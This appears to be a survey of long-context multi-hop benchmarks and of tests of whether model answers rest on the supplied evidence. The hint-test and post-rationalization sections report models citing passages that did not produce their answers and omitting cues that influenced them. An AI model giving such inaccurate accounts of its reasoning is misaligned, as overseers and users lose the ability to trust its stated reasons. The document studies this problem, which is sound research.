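In the parents task, the model must name every node that links to a given node. The parents of c3 are b7 and d9. In the breadth-first search task, it starts from one node and reports the nodes a certain number of steps away. The only node two steps from a1 is c3. The model has to find b7 and d9 before it can look for the next links, so these nodes act like bridge entities. Mai and Attia note that a single pass through the list isn't enough, because a link may come before the one that makes it relevant.

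Scores are F1, computed on the set of nodes the model returns. The table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5. A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results.

| Task and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
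| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The parents task requires a model to find scattered facts but not to chain them. In four of five runs at 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 missed only one node in one problem, and in the fifth it missed none. Trouble finding individual links is therefore unlikely to explain the nine points it lost on breadth-first search at the same length. The model may have lost track of the nodes it had reached, or missed some of the many further lookups that each step required.

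This differs from the pattern in small models, where Zhang and colleagues traced most multi-hop errors to overlooked evidence. In the strongest models, combining facts may have become harder than finding them, at least when a task involves many facts.

Mythos 5 scored 8.9 points lower on breadth-first search than on parents at 256,000 tokens and 18.1 points lower at one million. A small loss of accuracy at each link could explain the wider gap. If F1 is treated as the chance of reaching a node three links away, the breadth-first search score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens corresponds to following each link correctly 97 percent of the time, and the score of 79.4 at one million corresponds to 93 percent. But the longer problems may also have more nodes to report, in which case length wouldn't account for the whole drop.

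Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's scores on the parents task also fell steeply, by 16 and 32 points respectively. Both models seem to have had trouble with retrieval itself at a million tokens.

GraphWalks is an imperfect substitute for questions about documents. Its node names carry no meaning, whereas a passage about an architect's childhood gives a model several clues that the passage may be relevant. Xu and colleagues' training also improved multi-hop answers but hardly changed GraphWalks scores.

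Anthropic's next two system cards, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, report only ProgramBench in their long-context sections, so they don't extend this series. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3 percent for Fable 5 and 85.4 percent for Opus 5.

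Anthropic prefers this benchmark because its tasks use up to a million tokens of context and resemble customers' work. But most of that context builds up while the model works, and the score combines reading with programming skill, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can connect two facts in a long document.

### Longer deductions in shorter texts

ProloNg varies the number of deductive steps as well as the length. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* builds the test from facts and rules in the style of Prolog, a programming language for logic. An invented item might contain these statements among many others:

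- Edith Marlow designed a library.
- Anyone who designed a library belongs to the guild.
- Anyone who belongs to the guild may vote in Velmouth.

The model has to determine whether Marlow may vote in Velmouth, which takes two applications of a rule. Deeper items need many more.

Eight reasoning models' accuracy fell to chance as the deductions became deeper, although the inputs never exceeded 62,000 tokens, a small fraction of a million-token window. A model can therefore fail at long chains well before the input fills its context window, and a test of two-hop questions would miss this failure. Most questions about documents need far fewer steps than the hardest ProloNg items, so the result matters more for tasks such as tracing a rule through a long legal code than for questions like the Velmouth one.

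### Questions about real documents

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) created AA-LCR to resemble office work. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, each about 100,000 tokens long. Company reports account for 63 of the questions, and the rest concern material such as government consultations, legal documents and academic papers. An invented example is "Which of these five companies increased its operating margin most between 2023 and 2024?" No document states the answer, so the model has to collect ten figures or more and compare them.

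Undergraduates wrote the questions and tried them on three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, to make sure the questions were hard enough. Other people then answered them from the same documents. Each person typically got 40 to 60 percent right on the first attempt, but every question had at least one tester who answered it correctly.

OpenAI's o3 was the best model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR* benchmark in August 2025, scoring 69 percent. By November 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led version 1.1 with 88.7 percent. Step 5 Preview scored 88.3 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 86.3 percent. The best model's error rate fell from 31 to about 11 percent in fifteen months, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable because the benchmark version changed.

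With only 100 questions, a score near 88 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-LCR among its legacy tests and leaves it out of its main index.

AA-LCR is good evidence that models can combine information from about 100,000 tokens of real text, but weaker evidence that they can answer bridge questions. In the operating-margin example, the question identifies every figure the model needs, so the model can look them up in any order, as with many NeoQA questions. Some AA-LCR questions, such as those that track relationships across legal documents, probably have a bridge, but a single overall score doesn't separate results on these questions from the rest.

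The best models still do much worse on medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses long, fragmented records like those insurance staff review. A response passes only if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7 percent.

Separate scores for completeness and accuracy suggest that models fail in different ways. Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rate of complete responses, at 64.8 percent. Only 41.7 percent of its responses passed, so about 23 percent must have been complete but contradicted the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol seems to have made few false claims but left a lot out. It had the highest accuracy, at 98.9 percent, but its pass rate wasn't among the top three. If accuracy is the share of responses without a contradiction, no more than about 43 percent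 of its responses can have been complete.

Such omissions could be recognition failures, though a model may also detect a detail and leave it out as unimportant. The pass rates depend on medical judgement and strict grading as well as multi-hop ability.

Strict grading also greatly lowers scores on GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional PDFs. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2. A response passes only if it meets every criterion, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one independently 92 percent of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks. The PDFs average 46 pages, probably well below 100,000 tokens, and include charts and tables that a model can misread, so low scores here are weak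 evidence that models struggle with length.

### Why scores from different developers rarely match

Developers can report very different numbers under the same benchmark name. Mai and Attia started their leaderboard partly for this reason. They found that Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR that outsiders couldn't use, and that Meta hadn't specified which needle test it ran on Llama 4. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) also advises against comparing MRCR v2 scores from different sources, partly because OpenAI's figures use a very high reasoning setting.

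OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in its own research environment or through its API and reported the highest score from any effort setting, so customers who use a lower setting may get worse results. The announcement gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it shows an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but not a lead over competitors.

Differences in length labels also make scores hard to compare. According to R&D World, a trade magazine, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 percent on MRCR v2 at 128,000 tokens and 26.3 percent at one million. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at one million in Anthropic's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 percent on inputs from 512,000 tokens up to a million. Because the reported lengths differ and each developer used its own settings, the difference of about two points between Opus 4.6 and Sol doesn't show which model was better.

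Comparisons on GraphWalks have the same problem. R&D World compares Anthropic's Mythos, at 80.0 percent, with GPT-5.5, at 45.4 percent, and notes that the developers grouped lengths differently. The first figure equals the average of Mythos Preview's breadth-first scores at 256,000 and one million tokens, 85.7 and 74.3, while the second is GPT-5.5's score at one million alone. When both models are compared at one million tokens, the gap is 29 points instead of 35.

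Even those scores may not be fully comparable, because Anthropic changed the GraphWalks scoring and wording. In the published version, a model could get no credit for correctly reporting that a node had no parents, whereas Anthropic gives full credit. Anthropic also clarified that the model should report only nodes at exactly the stated distance. In the invented graph, a model that included closer nodes would answer b7, d9 and c3 instead of c3 alone, for an F1 of 50 percent. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI, so if OpenAI used the original version, these differences could explain some of GPT-5.5's deficit.

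Outsiders also can't fully repeat Anthropic's longest test, because its problems exceed the one-million-token limit of the company's public API. Tests that a third party runs on every model under the same conditions, such as HELM Long Context and AA-LCR, avoid most of these difficulties, but their longest inputs are much shorter.

### How far natural questions have gone

The table lists the highest score on each main test at the lengths discussed here.

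| Test | Material | Input length in tokens | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Real documents | About 100K | 88.7, Kimi K3 |
| Padded HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs, mostly unrelated | About 170K | 70, GPT-4.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Artificial graph | 256K | 91.1, Claude Mythos 5 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | Artificial conversation | 256K to 512K | 100, GPT-6 Astra |
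| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Artificial graph | 1M | 79.4, Claude Mythos 5 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | Artificial conversation | 512K to 1M | 96.3, GPT-6 Astra |

Existing benchmarks cover natural questions about real documents well at around 100,000 tokens. LongBench Pro, a 2026 benchmark in English and Chinese, extends this coverage to 256,000. The context for HotpotQA questions can be padded to any length, but the added paragraphs are unrelated to the question and to each other. A real case file is harder in this respect because the same people and events come up throughout.

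Novels are long, coherent texts. ∞Bench includes multiple-choice questions about them, and its inputs average about 200,000 tokens across all tasks. GPT-4.1 answered 97 percent of these questions correctly in Mai and Attia's tests, which left out the longest books. ∞Bench replaces the names of main characters so that models can't rely on memory. In one example, however, the text still opens with "The InGen Incident", and the question is which dinosaur attacked a certain character. A model that recognised *Jurassic Park* could work out the answer without reading to the end.

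The scores that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 between 512,000 and a million tokens come from tests on artificial text. One reason may be the work needed to write good questions about real documents. More than a dozen students wrote and checked the 100 questions in AA-LCR, which uses inputs of about 100,000 tokens, and people still got about half of them wrong on the first attempt. A bridge question about a million-token case file would also require someone to check that none of the other 750,000 words offered a shortcut to the answer.

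## Tests of whether correct answers rest on the supplied evidence

Researchers test whether correct answers rest on the supplied text instead of memory or guesswork by asking models to cite their evidence, checking their written reasoning step by step, or changing the input to see whether the answer changes. Only a few of these tests vary input length.

### Asking for the lines behind an answer

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee and colleagues number every line of the input and have the model return an answer and the lines that support it. For the Velmouth question, a complete reply would be "Harnwick" plus the line numbers of Passages A and B. They score the answer and the cited lines separately and, as in HotpotQA, add a joint score that requires both to be right.

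The main test extends NoLiMa, whose questions share few words with the evidence. One line of a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. In the one-fact version, the model has to supply the fact that brandade contains fish. In the two-fact version, another line describes brandade as a dish made with salted cod, so the text contains both hops. The line about the person is always in the middle of the text, while the line about the food is at the start, a third of the way in, two thirds of the way in or at the end.

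The inputs range from 10,000 to one million characters, and a million characters is only about 240,000 tokens. Each model gets 16 combinations of needle and position per length, so each case changes the score by 6.25 percentage points and results at any one length are noisy. The table shows how often, in percent, models cited each fact in the two-fact version.

| Model | Fact about the person | Fact about the food |
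|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1 | 29.4 |

The line about the food shares the word "brandade" with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. This probably explains why o3-mini cites it much more often than the line about Stuart. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 usually leave out the food line, which is puzzling because it should be easier to find.

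### What a missing citation shows

GPT-4o may leave out the second fact because it can answer without it. In the one-fact version, where the text never gives the ingredients, it answered 75 to 94 percent of the two-hop questions correctly at every length up to 500,000 characters when asked only for an answer. It evidently could identify the ingredients of brandade and cappuccino without the text. If it did the same in the two-fact version, citing only the line about Stuart would accurately report what it took from the text, but the answer would not rest fully on the supplied evidence.

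Another version of the test replaces the food fact with a false one that no model can know from training, such as "falafel contains minced lamb". On average, models cited the false line 4.6 points less often than the true one, and they cited the line about the person 7.4 points less often than before. If they left out only facts they already knew, they would have cited the false line more often. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain all the missing citations, though some models may have found the false line and rejected it.

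When the food fact was false, the average share of right answers fell from 76.2 to 69.2 percent, and the average joint score fell from 49.9 to 44.0. The gap between these averages narrowed slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although Banerjee and colleagues write that it widens under contradiction. Sonnet 4.5's answer score fell by about 16 points and GPT-4.1's joint score by about 13, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were much more stable. A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the false line, because if Stuart is the only character whose diet the text describes, naming him is a good guess.

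Joint scores are much lower on real news articles. Banerjee and colleagues gave models questions that need two to four facts, along with all the articles containing those facts and 20 other articles, about 58,000 tokens in total. The closed models answered 50 questions and the open-weight models about 200.

| Model | Right answer | All evidence cited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
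| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5 got 43 of the 50 questions right but cited all the evidence for only 14 of those. Some of this shortfall may come from the grading. A news story often repeats a fact in several sentences, and a model gets credit only for citing the one that the dataset marks. The score also requires every marked line but doesn't penalise extra ones, so a model that cites many lines has an advantage.

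A citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that confirms it. The paper calls this post-rationalization and counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

Training models to answer correctly doesn't seem to reduce post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage that didn't produce its sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared two search agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, with the base model they were trained from using reinforcement learning. Across four datasets, the rate of post-rationalization changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, with no change statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper points out that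 the training objectives don't measure whether the cited passage produced the sentence, so the model isn't penalized for citing the wrong one.

### Does citing improve the answer?

Banerjee and colleagues report that asking for citations raised the accuracy of Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but their detailed results are less uniform. The next table averages the results for two-hop questions over those lengths, or over as much of that range as fits a model's context window.

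| Model | Longest input included | Answer only | With citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 900K characters | 72.3 | 91.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 700K | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 700K | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 900K | 40.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 900K | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 500K | 79.2 | 45.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained accuracy at some lengths but lost it at 600,000, 700,000 and 900,000 characters. GPT-4o did far worse with citations at every length in this range. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it instructs the model to use only the text and to reply "NA" if the text doesn't contain the answer. These questions use the one-fact version, which never gives the ingredients of brandade, so a model that follows the instruction strictly could decline to answer.

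Citing may help other models because the example reply lists the line numbers before the answer, which encourages the model to find the evidence first. On two-hop questions, however, a prompt that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and no citations beat the citation prompt for every model, by 27.2 points on average. Adding the same short reasoning to the citation prompt raised accuracy by 12.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing out the reasoning steps.

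On the news questions, the two prompts differed by one sentence. Asking for citations raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 82 percent and GPT-5's from 82 to 86 percent, the latter a difference of only two questions. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 75 to 54 percent. Weaker models seem to have trouble answering and citing at the same time.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

A model that relies on the supplied text should decline to answer when the text doesn't contain the answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tests this with documents that a program generated from a database. Some questions ask about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others ask about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to these questions is a fabrication. Because the program has a record of every fact, it can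 grade replies without a human or another model.

The study covers 35 open-weight models, 11 of which could handle all three input lengths. The table shows the percentage of these unanswerable questions for which models made up an answer.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 35.7 |
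| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 17.6 | 10.5 | 46.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 71.6 |
| Average of all 11 models | 24 | 27 | 40 |

The two GLM models account for much of the jump at 200K. Without them, the averages rise more steadily and by less, from 26 to 30 to 36 percent. The lowest rates Roig found at each length don't form a single trend either. GLM 4.5 had the first two, 1.2 and 3.2 percent, but it was not tested at 200K, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate, 10.3 percent.

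The 11 models' average accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions fell from 84.8 percent at 32K tokens to 60.9 percent at 200K. Accuracy fell most on questions that require joining, counting or comparing facts across documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93.1 to 60.7 percent on these, but still answered 81.7 percent of single-document questions correctly at 200K. However, longer inputs contain more documents to combine, so some of these questions probably became harder in themselves.

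A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still make up answers when the document doesn't contain them. At a context length of 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90 percent of single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 53 percent of the unanswerable ones. The study behind these figures included no closed models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

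### When the text contradicts what the model knows

A more direct test is to change a fact in the supplied text, such as Marlow's childhood town, and see whether the answer changes too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier studies whose results depend heavily on how researchers made the change. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another and found that models still gave the memorized answer 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported the new answer, and models gave the answer in the text 96 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorized answer in fewer than 3.6 percent of cases.

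*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when the text contradicted a model's parametric knowledge, the model became steadily more likely to answer from memory as the context grew. This may be compatible with the previous result, which might suggest that longer inputs reduce reliance on memory. Many passages of evidence can reinforce the text's version of a fact, whereas a long text with little evidence makes that version harder to find. A model that misses the altered passage can fall back on what it remembers.

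If a model can answer from memory when it fails to retrieve the evidence, ordinary benchmarks can hide retrieval failures. As the context gets longer, accuracy on well-known facts would then decline more slowly than the model's use of the text.

Some multi-hop questions require a model to combine a new fact in the prompt with knowledge from training. For example, if a prompt states that Marlow grew up in Paris and asks in which country she grew up, the model has to take the city from the prompt and supply the country itself. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested two-hop questions of this kind and found that models repeatedly either ignored the new premise or followed the context so closely that they failed to use relevant knowledge. Simple fine-tuning didn't solve this, because it taught models shortcuts or damaged their stored knowledge.

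*Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that require different amounts of knowledge. Contradictory text lowered performance on every type except those that mainly require copying from the passage. When a task called for the model's own knowledge, models relied on that knowledge more if the passage was implausible. Results from the false food facts may therefore not generalize, since a model that rejects the claim that falafel contains lamb may still accept a realistic correction, such as a new address in a case file.

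### Checking each step of the reasoning

These tests cover answers and citations, but the intermediate steps of a chain of thought can also contain unsupported claims. To study such claims, Pham and colleagues collected 160,000 reasoning traces from ten models on four datasets, including MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They had a language model criticise a sample of the steps in its own words, grouped about 30,000 criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight types of error.

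Four error types concern evidence, and they make up at least 97 percent of the errors on the two multi-hop datasets. The examples here are invented.

| Error type | Example of a faulty step |
|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | "Marlow moved to Harnwick as a baby." |
| Contradiction | "The Velmouth Library opened in 1913." |
| Confusion | "Marlow grew up in Pelldon." |
| Evidence neglect | "The passages do not say where Marlow grew up." |

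The first claim appears in neither passage. The second conflicts with Passage A, which gives the year as 1931, and the third attributes Thomas Reddy's home town to Marlow. The other four types are errors of logic, such as reversing an "if–then" statement or drawing too strong a conclusion. They occur mostly in exam questions about arguments.

Human annotators labelled a test set of 437 reasoning traces. They judged 44 percent of the steps on MuSiQue questions and 49 percent of those on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions unfaithful to the context. Of the multi-hop traces with at least one unfaithful step, 51.6 percent still ended in the right answer, so a model can answer correctly even when some of its reasoning is unsupported. The team chose traces on which three judge models had disagreed, so these rates are higher than one would expect in normal use and don't establish how often this happens.

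Automatic detection of unfaithful steps is useful but far from reliable. The best F1 scores were 80.5 on MuSiQue, by GPT-5.4, and 83.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Flagging every step would score about 61 on MuSiQue if F1 treats unfaithful steps as the class to detect. Describing the error types in the prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's average over all four datasets from 68.8 to 77.5.

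Pham and colleagues did not vary input length. *LongForge* (2026) examines longer documents, but it audits training data instead of model outputs. It ran an automatic analyzer on 1,000 examples from each of seven long-context training sets. Nearly a quarter of the reasoning steps did not follow from their inputs, so a model trained on these sets is also trained on unsupported claims. The amount of evidence needed barely grew as documents got longer, so the sets give a model little training in combining many distant facts.

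Deeper reasoning in these sets also tended to be correct less often, with a rank correlation of −0.25 between depth and correctness. This is partly expected, since a longer chain has more steps that can fail.

### Training models to restate their evidence

Rewarding right answers can make reasoning less faithful. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its multi-hop F1 rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its faithfulness score, judged by a larger Qwen model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for context-faithful steps raised F1 to 40.1 and faithfulness to 74.6. For Qwen3-8B, faithfulness fell from 78.3 to 76.1 with answer rewards alone and rose to 79.1 with both rewards. The models that judged faithfulness came from the same two families as those that labelled the training data, so some of the gain could reflect the judges' biases.

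Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, train models to restate facts from the text as they reason. They build the training data as follows:

1. A stronger model, from Google's Gemini 3.1 series, receives a HotpotQA or MuSiQue question with its gold evidence and writes out the reasoning. When a step needs a fact, it quotes that fact between markers and continues the sentence.
2. A filter keeps a trace only if the format and answer are right, every quotation comes from the gold evidence, and GPT-4o can answer the question from the quotations alone.
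3. The team inserts the gold passages into unrelated novels and articles of 32K, 64K or 128K tokens.

A smaller model first learns to reproduce these traces from the long inputs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it on the same four criteria. The requirement that the quotations be sufficient matters for multi-hop questions. A trace that quotes only Passage B passes the check on where quotations come from, but it should fail the sufficiency check because Passage B alone doesn't show that Marlow designed the library. The sufficiency check is imperfect because GPT-4o may be able to answer a Wikipedia-based question from its training data, without relying on the quotations.

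This training raised the average F1 of Qwen3-8B's citations against the annotated evidence from 41.2 to 51.0 over five question sets. The model also became more selective, restating about 7 facts per trace instead of 22. The next table shows answer F1 on HotpotWikiQA, a multi-hop set that keeps the questions fixed while the context grows.

| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 38.5 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
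| Qwen3-8B with REFACT | 48.6 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

REFACT improved this model's answers at every length, but both versions lost about 20 points between 16K and 128K. A model can restate a fact only after finding it, so the method probably leaves much of the retrieval problem unsolved.

Jin and colleagues also tested the model on passages that contradict well-known facts. On multi-hop questions, REFACT raised the share of answers that exactly matched the text's version from 54.5 to 64.2 percent and lowered the share that followed the model's memory from 22.3 to 18.2 percent. These results are better evidence than citation scores that the training made answers depend more on the text, although the trained model still followed its memory in almost a fifth of cases.

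### Does the reasoning reflect the computation?

To test process faithfulness, researchers have to intervene and compare the effect with what the model writes. They can change a passage, add a hint to the prompt or alter a reasoning step.

In a hint test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a cue added, such as a claim that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue influenced it, and a process-faithful trace should mention the cue. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The models' unfaithful traces were longer than their faithful ones.

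*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers at rates from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers.

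These rates also depend on the grading method. On the 10,276 cases in which hints changed answers, three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

Hint tests detect when a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. In questions about documents, the opposite error, citing a passage that had no effect on the answer, is often more worrying. A model could mention every hint that influenced it and still make this error, so high scores on hint tests don't establish that it used the passages it cites.

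Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written reasoning steps matter by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answers changed. According to Young, the effect varied substantially between tasks. To avoid such artificial changes, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop the original reasoning after each step, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer. They call a step consequential if it changes that rate by more than 10 percentage points.

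In tests on mathematics problems with small Qwen3 models, relatively few reasoning steps substantially changed the chance of reaching the final answer, and these consequential steps were hard to recognise from the text. One trace contained two similar-looking remarks about a possible error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models used as judges identified consequential steps better than a simple baseline but far less well than the measurements would allow. Even judges trained for the task did poorly when the final answer was right.

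For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, 61 percent of responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. The evidence does not fully support this interpretation, because each of the 50 continuations contained new reasoning. The model may still need to write out some reasoning even if no single step is decisive.

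These process tests used short exam questions or mathematics problems, not long documents. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of process faithfulness that varies input length. *Harnessing the Unseen* comes closest, but it measures only whether answers follow the text or the model's memory, not whether the written reasoning accurately reflects which one the model used.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could place the two Velmouth passages in inputs of 1,000, 100,000 and one million tokens, giving Marlow's childhood town as "Harnwick" in half the runs and "Dunsey" in the other half. At each length, they would record how often the answer follows the change and how often the model cites Passage B. If answers followed the change less often in longer inputs while citations stayed common, the added length would be making the stated reasoning less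 faithful.

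## Comparisons with retrieval and running memory

Many of the problems with long inputs would matter less if a model read only a little text at a time. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks passages and the model reads only those. A memory agent reads the whole text in pieces and keeps notes. Both methods can lose a fact before the model uses it. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of RAG and reading the full text, and reports that their conclusions were contradictory. One of those studies found that reading the full text gave better answers when resources allowed it and that retrieval was cheaper.

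### Why one search often misses the second passage

A typical search system cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk and the question into vectors, and the system ranks the chunks by

similarity(q, c) = q · c / (|q| |c|)

It then passes the *k* highest-ranked chunks to the model. This favors chunks that resemble the question, but the passage needed for a later hop may not resemble it. In the Velmouth example, Passage A should rank high because it mentions the library and its architect. Passage B mentions neither, so it would probably rank below the distractor about Thomas Reddy, architect of the Velmouth swimming baths, which has more in common with the question.

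In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee and colleagues counted how many chunks a search must return to include every needed line in every test case. They used their own version of NoLiMa, where the question "Which character cannot eat brandade?" shares no words with the line about Stuart being vegan. In texts of a million characters, or about 5,730 chunks, one-hop questions needed 96 chunks and two-hop questions needed 890. Each figure is the number needed for the hardest case, so most questions need fewer.

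Searching by matching words instead of vectors did worse. On one text, it needed 307 chunks instead of 104 for one-hop questions and 1,061 instead of 920 for two-hop questions. A reranker, a model that reads the question together with each chunk and scores the pair, cut the two-hop number on the same text from 920 to 149. The reranker can use its own knowledge that brandade contains fish. It would have less information to use with Passage B, because neither that passage nor the question says that Marlow designed the library.

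### Ten chunks compared with full articles

Banerjee and colleagues also tested retrieval on their news questions, which come from MultiHop-RAG, a question set based on 609 articles. The ten highest-ranked chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19 percent.

Retrieval is more likely to miss something with each additional fact a question requires. In a sample of 50 questions, the top ten retrieved chunks contained about half of the individual facts. If retrieval found each fact half the time, independently of the others, it would find both facts for 25 percent of two-fact questions and all four for 6 percent of four-fact questions.

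The table shows the percentage of those 50 questions that three models answered correctly when asked to cite their evidence.

| Model | 10 chunks | 200 chunks | Full articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 |

Comparing the first and last columns favors the full-article input, which always included the needed articles, while the search had to look through all 609. GPT-5's 26-point gap also amounts to only 13 questions. With 200 chunks, the input was nearly as long as the full articles and contained all the evidence for 90 percent of questions. The gap then narrowed to 8–12 points.

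With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, even though the chunks contained all the marked evidence for only 14. At least 16 correct answers came without all the marked evidence. Some chunks may have repeated a missing fact in a sentence that the dataset doesn't mark, but GPT-5 may also have guessed or remembered some answers.

### Searching and reading the same papers

A fairer comparison, QASPER-MP, gives both methods the same 11 research papers. Each question concerns one paper and identifies it by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The model either reads all 11 papers or sees only the three paragraphs that a search ranks highest. Answering takes two steps, identifying the paper and finding the right paragraph in it. Bridge questions also take two steps, but their difficulty is different.

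On the 38 questions answerable from the papers, all five models did better with the full papers than with retrieval. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 with the papers and 0.55 with the better of two retrieval formats, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70 and 0.57. For any single model, a difference this small could be due to chance. A larger test with 150 answerable questions and three open-weight models gave the same result, with GLM-5.2 averaging 0.74 with the papers and 0.48 with retrieval.

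Averages over all 50 questions were much closer because models using retrieval declined to answer more often, which helped them on the 12 questions that had no answer in the papers. With the plain retrieval format, they also declined 24 to 40 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18 percent when they read everything.

Some of these failures are easy to fix. A paragraph cut from a paper usually doesn't name its authors or title, so the search can't match it to the question's description of the paper. In a harder version with about 280 papers, Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before computing the vectors. The share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5 to 61.0 percent, and GPT-5's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61. That was still below the 0.76 it scored when it read the 11-paper set in full.

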